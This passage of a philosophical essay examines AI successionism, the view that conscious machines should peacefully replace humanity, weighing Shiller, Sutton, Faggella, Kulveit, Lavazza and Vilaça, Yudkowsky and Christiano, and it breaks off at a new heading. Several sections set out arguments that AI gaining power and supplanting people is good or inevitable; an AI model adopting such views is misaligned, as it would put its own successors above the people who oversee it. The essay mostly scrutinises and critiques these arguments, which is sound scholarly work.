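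The comparison does show that a preference can be reasonable without an impartial justification. A father needn't prove that his daughter is better than the girl next door before he pays for her piano lessons, but he may not steal the other girl's medicine. If loyalty to humanity works the same way, people may refuse to let machines replace them, but they may not torture or enslave conscious machines.

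It is harder to say what would justify the loyalty. On Kolodny's account, much of a parent's reason to favour a child comes from their shared history, and nobody shares such a history with eight billion people. Loyalty to humanity is more like patriotism, which can attach people to compatriots they will never meet. Racists claim a similar bond, but they have usually defended it with falsehoods about other groups. Panickssery can grant that the machines may be smarter and kinder than we are and still not want them to replace us. This distinguishes her loyalty from the usual kind of racism, but it doesn't prove that the loyalty is justified.

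Panickssery's relatives are also living people, and sterilizing them against their will would wrong them. In the replacement future, people might choose to stop having children, in which case nobody would be exchanging an existing daughter for a kinder one. The loss would be more like the end of a family line, which people often regret but seldom consider a crime. Like many people, Panickssery wants her descendants to exist, but the horror of giving up one's family doesn't automatically extend to people who have not been born.

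She says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, and conscious machines could be just as partial to machines. Her argument therefore gives humans a reason to want humanity to continue, but doesn't show that the universe would be worse off if humanity ended. Toby Handfield thinks the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason.

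### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judge human extinction. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called it bad. Other participants compared three outcomes, adapted from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and then said which of the two differences was greater. Choosing the step from 80 to 100 per cent suggests that someone sees extinction as uniquely bad, beyond the additional deaths.

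Some participants saw a different version. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
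|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 | Not asked |
| Catastrophe sterilizes people | 47 | 29 | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | Not asked |
| Very long, happy future if humanity survives | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The researchers conclude that people think mainly about the victims and tend to neglect the lost future. The zebra result supports this, since people seem to find it easier to think about the fate of a species when they care less about its members. The sterilization version is close to Scheffler's infertility scenario, but even there fewer than half found extinction uniquely bad, and among Americans the increase over the first version was not statistically significant. Scheffler never claimed that universal infertility would be much worse than 80 per cent infertility, so this doesn't refute him, but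 it suggests that attachment to humanity as such is not the first thing most people think of.

The version with the happy future had the largest effect, but the reason is unclear because that version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Some participants may have been responding to the lost happiness and others to the lost culture. Machine successors might preserve either without preserving humanity.

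*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey of Americans' views on AI itself. In 2023, some 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. People could want these bans because they are attached to humanity, fear for their safety, or don't want machines to suffer. To separate these motives, researchers would have to describe happy, conscious machines peacefully replacing humanity and ask whether anything had been lost.

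## The argument for replacing humanity with machines that live better

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can design conscious artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and which use resources more efficiently, we should peacefully arrange our own extinction and leave the planet to them.

### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way they choose. Such minds could fall in love, enjoy mathematics and write novels about self-doubt. The most disputed part of this assumption is that they would be conscious, which Shiller does not try to prove. He gives his basic reason in a footnote. If our behaviour comes from interactions between neurons, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then we could build creatures that act as we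 do, and it would be hard not to think that they have experiences too.

He also assumes that leaving our faults out of the machines will be comparatively easy. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so people age, want things they can't have, and treat one another cruelly. A designer would not have to copy any of this. But leaving it out seems harder than he suggests. Language models now get most of their traits from training, which gives developers much less control than an engineer has over the parts of an engine, so people may learn to build intelligent machines well before they learn to build contented ones.

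Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. A country's energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or so, a different policy would have led to different people being born. If we burn fuel freely and the people of 2200 live badly as a result, none of them would have been better off under another policy, because none of them would have been born. Most people still think it would be wrong to burn the fuel. Shiller calls that conviction the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, and tries to show that anyone who accepts it should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle.

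Shiller disputes the reply that it is wrong to make lives worse but optional to make them better. He thinks this distinction fails when our choice determines who exists. Burning the fuel doesn't lower anybody's well-being, but it brings about a group of people who live badly when we could have had a different group who live well. If it is wrong to choose the worse-off group for a small gain, he sees no good reason to deny that we should choose the better-off group at a small sacrifice. He adds that almost any large policy both helps and harms future people, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

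This is a good argument about which people should come next. Shiller extends it to machines using Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He says that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, it is irrelevant that it is made of silicon. But Savulescu had in mind a couple who will have a baby whichever embryo they pick. Shiller's couple has more to lose, because they would be giving up a human child for something that may not be their child at all.

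The remaining premise is that resources are finite. The land, energy, effort and raw materials that sustain human lives could instead sustain more and better artificial ones. Without this premise, people would not have to choose, because they could build the machines and still have children.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end either because people had artificial children instead of human ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. He would not stop anyone from having a human child, and he leaves open whether refusing to replace ourselves would be wrong. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing". In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should also end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

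### Imperfection, repair and variety

One of the three objections Shiller answers is that life needs difficulty, because people get little out of effortless success. Shiller agrees, but replies that we could give machines difficulties too, in whatever amount was best for them. We could even design a machine that looks for love and usually fails because it is insecure. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human beings already had the ideal amount of misery, and nobody behaves as if they did. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate being solvent later. This reply mostly succeeds, though a climber might think less of her climb if she learned that someone had built the mountain to challenge her.

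Another objection is that we could use medicine to remove our own faults. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and most of our traits come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. He observed in 2017 that AI was advancing much faster than the treatment of emotional problems, and the gap has widened since. Even perfected humans would still need farmland and living space.

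One objection is that humanity adds to the variety of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do, and deserves preservation for the same reason. Shiller replies that designers could produce creatures far more varied than human beings, and that humans have destroyed much natural variety. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied, and he suggests that a token number of people could stay on in small communities. He concedes more here than he admits, because a species with a few thousand members is not extinct, and his thesis was that we should make humanity extinct.

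He does not discuss love of humanity as a separate objection. He calls our attachment to the species understandable, but compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

Shiller accepts that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. He thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind exists, but points out that this doubt doesn't affect the moral question, since we might one day find out.

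### What the last people would lose

The Future Beneficence Principle applies only if it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Shiller's argument therefore works only if people can die out in relative comfort. He says the last generation need not feel anguish, despair or loneliness, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company.

Company would deal with loneliness, but if Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is true, it would not restore people's confidence in the value of what they do. The machines would have to carry on what people had been doing. Handfield, in *A good exit*, describes the loss more exactly. He treats the well-being of a generation as the sum of two parts:

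w = p + s

Here p stands for the private goods people produce and enjoy in their own lifetimes, such as meals and friendships, and s for the shared goods they get when later generations continue their projects. A last generation could have all of p but none of s. Handfield adds that later generations need not belong to our species to provide s, but they must be culturally continuous with us. If unrelated aliens happened to achieve what we had hoped our descendants would, that would not benefit us. So how much we would lose by being replaced depends largely on how much of s machines could supply.

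The size of s also varies between people. Trisel thinks writers and artists often have goals that extend beyond their lives, but he doubts that people who deliver the mail or look after patients care about leaving a trace that lasts thousands of years. He is probably right, but many of these people do want grandchildren.

Shiller's plan for a gradual decline reduces the harm more than his remark about company does. If everyone stopped having children today, all eight billion people now alive would belong to the last generation or the few before it. If couples instead had one child on average, each generation would be half the size of the one before. After five generations there would be about 250 million people, which would free most of the land and energy, but reaching one person would take some 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The last ten generations would contain only about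 a thousand people in total. Nobody alive now would be close to the end, and most couples would still have a child to bring up.

It is much less clear that humanity could disappear without force. The people who most want children would have more of them, and would tend to pass on that wish through their genes or their example. A voluntary decline would have to continue despite this for a thousand years. If Shiller's rule that nobody may stop anyone from having children holds throughout, the most likely result seems to be a small human population that persists.

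Even if everyone agreed to be replaced, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* implies that they would be wronging the ancestors who made sacrifices for posterity. That seems too strong, as it does in the case of the couple whose daughter becomes a gardener.

### An example with a fixed stock of resources

A made-up example shows how much depends on one's theory of value. Suppose 100 people are alive and will leave 1,000 units of resources when they die. A human life uses 10 of these units and a machine life uses 5. Each human gets 40 units of well-being from private goods, plus 10 from shared goods if other humans follow, 4 if only machines follow, and none if nobody does. Each machine gets 80 units of well-being in total.

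| Future | Each of the 100 people alive now | Later lives | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans continue | 50 | 100 humans at 40 | 9,000 | 45 |
| Machines replace humans | 44 | 200 machines at 80 | 20,400 | 68 |
| Nobody follows | 40 | None | 4,000 | 40 |
| Mostly machines, with a few humans | 50 | 10 humans at 40 and 180 machines at 80 | 19,800 | 68.3 |

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, which puts replacement far ahead of a human future. The average view divides that sum by the number of people and machines who ever live in the example, and it also ranks replacement higher. The harm to the last people hardly matters on either view. Even if losing posterity made their lives worth nothing to them, replacement would still have a total of 16,000 and an average of about 53.

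On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Each of the 100 people loses 6 units if machines replace humanity. Nobody benefits, at least if coming into existence is not a benefit, because machines that nobody built would not be missing anything. Replacement is therefore worse than a human future, however happy the machines are. If the machines carried on people's projects so well that the 100 lost nothing, neither outcome would be worse for anyone, so neither would be worse on this view. The loss to the 100 people therefore decides the matter here, although it makes almost no difference on the other two views.

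Somebody could use the person-affecting view to reject Shiller's conclusion, but they would also have to accept that there is nothing wrong with burning the fuel and leaving the people of 2200 to live badly, since it is worse for none of them. Shiller has this in mind when he says that his critics might hold that we owe future generations little, which he calls an extreme position with few adherents.

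The total view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose engineers could build machines that each needed only 1 unit of resources but had just 20 units of well-being, half as much as the worst-off humans in the example. There could be 1,000 of them, which would raise the total to 24,400, higher than in any row of the table, but lower the average to about 22. Owen Clifton's paper *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, summarized by Queen's University, raises a similar problem for the utilitarian case against extinction, since a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. Shiller avoids the worst of this by requiring that the machines' lives be significantly better than ours.

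The last row of the table is a bigger problem for Shiller's argument. It assumes that a small human community continues, using a tenth of the resources, and that this would satisfy the people alive now. The total is only 3 per cent lower than under full replacement, the average is slightly higher, and nobody alive now is worse off than in a fully human future. If people need only a small number of human successors, then the argument supports a world with a great many machines but gives hardly any reason to end humanity.

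Uncertainty about consciousness makes this option look better still. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, full replacement would really be the empty future. With the numbers above, full replacement still has a higher expected total than a human future as long as the chance that the machines are conscious exceeds about 29 per cent. But keeping a human population going would let people change their minds if they learned more, which would be impossible after extinction.

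### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Shiller, citing Lenman, says that others have convincingly argued that an earlier end to humanity is not bad in itself. The argument is that humanity will end some day, so some generation will be the last and will see its projects cut short. Delaying the end only passes this misfortune to other people. In the example, if humans continue, the 100 people alive now keep their 10 units of shared goods, but the next 100 go without them. Handfield quotes Lenman as saying that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes "no very obvious difference" when this happens.

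Lenman considers the objection that humanity would be dying young, and replies that this means nothing unless history has a shape, as a human life does. The present will have been the species' childhood if people last for thousands of centuries, and its old age if they disappear tomorrow. Handfield supports him by comparing two imaginary species. One has a population the size of New York's and lasts a short time, and the other has a population the size of Swindon's and lasts a very long time. Both have the same number of individuals in total, with equally good lives, and he sees no reason to prefer the longer history.

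Lenman does not conclude that people should be indifferent to extinction. He compares a generation that learns it will be the last to someone who planned to have children and finds that they can't. Handfield adds that these personal reasons always favour delaying extinction. Delay benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last, and it is not worse for the people who end up last, because they would not have existed without it.

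The argument shows that we cannot spare humanity the misfortune of having a last generation, but when that generation comes could still matter. A longer history usually has more people in it, and the total view counts their lives as a gain. Cholbi makes a version of this reply to Lenman.

Lenman's argument helps Shiller less than the citation suggests. At most, it removes one objection to an early end, and it gives no reason to bring one about. The reasons Lenman does recognize against an early end are those of the last generation, and Shiller needs the harms to that generation to be small. And if the number of good lives did not matter from an impersonal standpoint, it would not matter from that standpoint whether the machines got to live good lives.

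### Three families of views about extinction

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, and sorts views about human extinction into three families. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short, so there would be nothing bad about everyone freely deciding not to have children. On further-loss views, the state that follows is also bad, because it lacks things such as future happiness, art, or the completion of science. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought everyone refusing to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. On pro-extinctionist views, the state that follows is better than humanity's continued existence. Most people who hold such views still condemn killing. David Benatar, for example, wants humanity to end by people no longer having children, because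 he thinks coming into existence is always a harm.

Shiller is a pro-extinctionist by this definition, but an unusual one. Unlike Benatar, who wants fewer beings because their lives contain pain, he wants many more because their lives could contain so much good. If machine successors were impossible, his argument would give him no reason to want humanity gone, and on the total view an empty planet would be a terrible loss. He favours terminal extinction for the same kind of reason that further-loss theorists dread final extinction, namely the good that future lives could contain.

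Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, could accept that a voluntary decline of the kind Shiller describes would not be bad. But an equivalence view gives no reason to start one. Torres doubts that the people now promoting machine successors intend anything so gentle, and compares the beings they want to build to an invasive species released on an island.

### Sutton and inevitability

Shiller's paper is careful and hypothetical. The best-known successionists today speak more freely and rely on different arguments. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks that succession is coming whether people want it or not. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons:

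1. No government or organization runs the world or speaks for all of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. Recent progress makes the third much easier to believe than it was a few years ago. The argument is still weaker than it looks, because governments that agree about little else have sometimes restrained a particular technology. They phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, without a world government. The last step is also only about power. Machines could gain most of the world's power while people went on living and having children, which would be the dependent future. Sutton's conclusion is broad enough to include rule by augmented humans.

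Even if succession were certain, that would not mean we should welcome it, as Sutton recognizes when he tells Patel that some possible outcomes are bad. He gives separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building one would be a triumph of that effort. He also sees succession as the fourth great stage in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars from dust, planets from stars, and life on planets. In this stage, living things design intelligent ones. In *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But a later stage is not necessarily better than an earlier one, since the stars eventually going out will also be a major stage.

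Sutton tells Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Patel replies that kinship would not settle much, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would resemble them. He thinks parents should try to make their children honest but not plan their careers, and that we should do the same for AI. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, though he agrees that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his first argument, because if succession is inevitable, it will happen even to people who would have refused it.

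He has been more optimistic elsewhere. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents were several decades away but would be an "unalloyed good". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. His critics object to the killing, which Shiller rules out, and few of them think human DNA is sacred either.

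### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants whatever replaces humanity to be a "worthy successor", a condition that Sutton mostly leaves out. On his podcast, where Sutton has been a guest, he asks in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* what should come after man and how we should define and create such a successor.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, may be the rarest thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked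 whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and produce kinds of bliss that we can't imagine.

Faggella's torch metaphor helps his case less than he seems to think, because lighting a second torch does not put out the first. To get from "we should create conscious machines" to "they should replace us", he needs something like Shiller's premise that humans and machines would compete for limited resources. That premise is weaker for Faggella than for Shiller, because Faggella expects the machines to spread far beyond the Earth.

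His guests did not all agree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps people flourish. Some of the others hoped to improve human beings and eventually upload their minds, but did not call themselves successionists. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with us, and accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing. That hope has the same weakness as a novelist's hope of living on in a language model, because the AI may experience nothing.

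Samuel answers, much as Williams did, that things are always valuable to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is an effective reply to arguments about what the universe wants. It is less effective against Shiller, who never makes such an argument, because conscious machines would also be someone, and their lives would be valuable to them. Samuel also does not defend keeping humanity exactly as it is. She thinks the usual humanist response, that people have certain fixed traits that technology must leave alone, is too simple for a species that has always been changing.

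### Why the view spreads

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that such ideas catch on, whether or not they are true, because they relieve a painful conflict. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, afraid of extinction, and used to thinking of new technology as progress. Believing that replacement by AI is noble and inevitable removes the conflict and lets the people building AI see themselves as heroes. Kulveit expects the pressure to resolve the conflict to be greatest among those closest to the work.

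He thinks people assemble successionism from already popular ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice, the image of machines as our children, and the belief that history moves in a fixed direction. He adds that AI models can now spread these ideas too, often in a milder form that emphasizes partnership between humans and machines.

The explanation is plausible, though Kulveit offers no test of it. A survey could check whether developers who worry more about catastrophe are more attracted to successionism than equally well-informed people outside the industry. Kulveit also concedes that people can resolve the same conflict in other ways, such as telling themselves it is better if responsible companies build AI first.

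Even if he is right about the cause, successionism could still be true, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. A smoker who wants to keep smoking has a motive to doubt a study linking smoking to cancer, but whether the study is flawed depends on its methods. Similarly, a developer's guilty conscience has no bearing on whether Shiller is right. That depends on whether machines could be conscious, whether we should make a small sacrifice to benefit future beings, and whether the sacrifice really would be small.

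Anyone can also explain an opponent's view this way. One commenter on Kulveit's essay objects to psychologizing opponents before answering their arguments, and says that someone could write a very similar essay about the spread of concern for AI safety. Kulveit replies that he has notes for something like that. Shiller likewise attributes his critics' resistance to bias. People who dread being replaced have a motive to believe that they are irreplaceable, but having that motive does not make them wrong.

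If successionism would spread among AI developers whether or not it was true, as Kulveit's account suggests, then its popularity among them is weak evidence that it is true. Samuel's report that staff from leading companies attended the symposium is therefore a good reason to pay attention to successionism, but not to believe it.

People's arguments can be studied without guessing at their motives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into chains of premises. On existential risk, they found that optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable but differed over how likely it was. Successionists reject that shared premise, so better forecasts alone would not settle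 the dispute with them.

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, and argues against it directly in an appendix. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. He also argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and that any such decision would be better left to those wiser humans. Finally, he warns that even if some form of succession might one day be desirable, it does not follow that the forms we are likely to get would be good. Shiller's argument, even if every premise is true, supports only the claim that some form might be desirable, because it applies only to machines that we know have excellent lives and to a humanity that has freely chosen to make way for them.

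## What a successor would have to share with us

Shiller argues that people should make way for machines even if humanity could otherwise continue. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça ask what people should leave behind if the Earth becomes uninhabitable for all carbon-based life. They propose silicon successors as a kind of insurance. In a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they explain that people would give an AI system as much knowledge as possible and train it to have human dispositions, preferably the better ones. They don't propose uploading people, because they think it is too difficult.

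Because the disaster would rule out human grandchildren anyway, these heirs only have to be better than an empty planet. But a parent, a novelist or someone who cares about the human story may want more from a successor. It might need to have experiences, to care about the things we care about, to be one of us, or to have taken over in a decent way.

### What the insurance would cover

Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, suggests that people might do better to spend money and effort on preventing extinction than on building successors. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can do both. They can, but an engineer who is building successors is not working on prevention, so it still matters which does more good.

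Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of dying out this century. The same money could either reduce that chance to 9 per cent or pay for machine successors that have a chance q of working if needed, and whose future would be worth a fraction v of ours. Spending it on prevention gains 0.01 of the value of a human future, and spending it on successors gains 0.1 × q × v of that value. Successors are the better use of the money if q × v is more than 0.1. If they have an even chance of working, their future must be worth more than a fifth of ours.

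The policy also has a gap, because AI itself might kill us. Lavazza and Vilaça hope the heirs might already be in place and able to resist a rogue superintelligence. Erler answers that friendly machines strong enough to do that could presumably have saved humanity too. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that an AI built to prevent extinction could also go wrong, which is a fair objection to relying on AI for prevention but doesn't close the gap in their own plan.

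### Experience

The value of the heirs' future depends partly on whether anyone would be there to enjoy it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how a rich society could end up with nobody in it, which his book *Superintelligence* compares to a Disneyland with no children. People upload their minds, and the uploads compete for work. They start buying arithmetic from specialist modules because it is cheaper than doing it themselves, then do the same with language and finally with decisions about their own lives. These more efficient uploads outcompete those that keep all their abilities. In the end there may be structures far more intricate than anything today, but no one whose welfare matters.

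He thinks this world would be worthless because none of the machines are conscious, not because they are made of silicon. In another of his scenarios, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, because humour, friendship and games no longer help anyone compete. So experience is not enough by itself. In a podcast interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin, the guest considers an even simpler case, a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. The guest's intuition is that what happens to this creature need not matter any more than what happens to an identical one with no experience.

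Lavazza and Vilaça allow that the machine heirs they describe might be unconscious. Erler finds this coherent, and thinks a person could in theory even survive as such a machine, if Parfit was right about survival and machines can have beliefs and memories without feeling anything. The machine could also have the goods of knowledge, virtue and achievement, if these are good for a person whether or not she experiences them.

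Erler sees little value in this kind of survival. He suggests that few people would choose extra years as something like a sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Many authors would accept dying before their books found readers, so the lack of readers in Erler's example may trouble them more than their own lack of conscious experience. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, each reaching new heights in its own field with no conscious observer. He doubts that such a world would have much value.

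In their reply to Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça argue that unconscious heirs could still be useful. Such heirs could be "active witnesses" to what people had done, or try to make conscious machines or recreate the natural processes that led to conscious life. The first suggestion is weak, because a security camera is a witness in the same sense. The second is much better, since a machine that looked after a seed bank for ten thousand years and then planted the seeds would have done something important even if it never felt anything.

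It is hard to tell whether any existing machine has experiences. Lavazza and Vilaça cite a study by Mei and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT-4 a personality questionnaire and tests of trust, fairness, cooperation and willingness to take risks. Its responses closely resembled those of people picked at random from many countries. But a model trained on human writing would tend to respond as people do whether or not it felt anything, so a model's statement that it is conscious is also weak evidence.

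In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported an experiment that relied less on what models have read about minds. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests the model has some access to its own internal states, but a system could monitor itself without feeling anything.

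Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret such results. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, is not yet convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. Schwitzgebel argued in 2025 that people will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, without knowing which theories are right. If he is right, the last people might have to approve their successors without knowing whether those successors would be conscious.

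This uncertainty matters most to parents. They want their child's life to go well for the child, and if welfare depends on experience, nothing can go well for a machine that feels nothing. The uncertainty matters less to someone who mainly wants a proof finished or a language kept in use, though even she may hope that somebody will eventually enjoy the result.

### Values

In the long run, what the first successors want may matter more than whether they are conscious. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people want), distinguishes an AI whose welfare matters from an AI that wants good things to happen. An unconscious machine that wanted the universe to contain happy beings could create them, while a conscious machine that didn't care about this might fill the universe with factories.

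*Losing the Future*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes how consciousness could disappear. An AI that was not conscious would probably have no reason to become so, and a conscious AI might remove its own consciousness if that served its goals better. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that thinking doesn't require consciousness, just as the chess computer Deep Blue did not need pleasure or pain to choose good moves. They also guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is significantly less than half.

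Their pessimism goes back to *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay in which Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. Leaving out just one value could make it almost worthless. A mind that had all our values except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another that valued the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself might forever feel like a great scientist without learning anything.

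Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that this view is narrow-minded because strange beings could find great value in goals we would never understand. He would be delighted by a galaxy full of such beings, but he thinks the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which a machine would have only if something put it there. Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, makes the same point about kindness, arguing that an alien ant queen need not wish us well just because we wish her well.

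The argument shows that good values are not guaranteed, but it is weaker evidence that they are unlikely. Much of it concerns the whole range of possible minds, whereas people train machines on human writing and then on human judgements rather than picking them at random from that range. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects such machines to share many of our moral concepts. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that pessimists often picture a stereotypical machine that only wants to make paperclips. Beren Millidge, in his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop (2025), also disputes that human values are an arbitrary set of specifications. But a machine could learn moral concepts without caring about them, an objection that also applies to Hanson's similar claim about culture.

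Robin Hanson argues instead that our human descendants' values will also drift far from ours, so machines with strange values would be nothing new. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents an exchange in which "Robin", evidently Hanson, predicts above all that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. "Katja" answers that only some changes are harmless. She enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy other food, but she does not want to stop valuing food she enjoys. She worries about AIs that want only profit. Robin says people already want profit, and Katja replies that they mostly want it as a means to other things, such as being liked.

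Hanson's point is weaker than a simple calculation makes it look, because human values do not simply drift. Every generation starts again with similar bodies, similar needs and years of dependence on adults. Suppose instead that each generation kept 99 per cent of the previous generation's values and replaced the rest at random. About half the original values would remain after 70 generations, or less than two thousand years, and almost none after 1,000 generations. Yet people have been falling in love and grieving for their children for far longer than that. Machines would lack these sources of stability. Human writing might provide another, but only for as long as machines kept training their own successors on it. Hanson could rightly answer that people who redesigned their bodies and brains would lose the original sources too.

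Christiano asks when an AI that was not aligned with us would still be a good successor. His standard is demanding: he would have to prefer giving the AI control to taking a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth at least 90. He thinks some unaligned AIs would pass, such as a civilization that evolved inside a computer simulation of the Earth and would have been as generous to other civilizations. He still prefers an aligned AI, because it would give people time to think before they did anything irreversible.

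Christiano's question is mainly about what successors would do with the rest of the universe, so a machine could pass his test and still throw away every human book, perhaps without malice. In a reply to Soares, Christiano argues that people care at least a little about the wishes of powerless creatures, and that AIs might too. Another commenter loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well but would not mind a future without them, and a successor could feel the same way about humans.

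Most people who want a legacy or a continuing story therefore need a successor with more specific values. An author needs readers who care about something she cared about, and someone with an unfinished project needs a successor who thinks it worth finishing. Parents are more tolerant, because they expect their children to disagree with them, within limits, and would even be a little disappointed by too close a match.

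### Choosing what to pass on

Someone would have to decide which human traits the insurance heirs should have. Lavazza and Vilaça want to leave out some of our selfishness, aggression and errors of reasoning. They admit that people disagree deeply about which traits are best, and they propose that machine learning could make the choice more effective and less controversial.

This seems too hopeful. A learning system needs examples and a measure of success, and people would disagree about those for the same reasons they disagree about the traits. Suppose designers had to decide whether the heirs should love their own offspring more than other machines' offspring. Training the system on what most people do would give one answer, and training it on what moral philosophers recommend might give another. Designers also might not be able to remove the faults without losing good traits, since the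 ambition that makes people mistreat colleagues also makes some of them write symphonies.

According to Lavazza and Vilaça, Glannon asks whether machines that always made the right choice would lack the freedom to choose wrongly, and so would be no better than fallible people. They reply that the machine heirs they envisage would not be infallible. These heirs would start with some of our best traits and would need enough freedom to cope with a planet on which no human could live. Nobody could predict what kind of society they would make. Lavazza and Vilaça agree with Glannon that machine learning does not guarantee much better successors, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge them.

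That freedom makes the heirs more like children, but it also weakens the insurance, because within a few generations the machines might discard everything their makers chose. Taking that freedom away could wrong them. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to treat them properly while also keeping them from threatening humanity. In Lavazza and Vilaça's scenario there are no people left to threaten, so the makers could allow their heirs more freedom.

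### Whether a machine could be one of us

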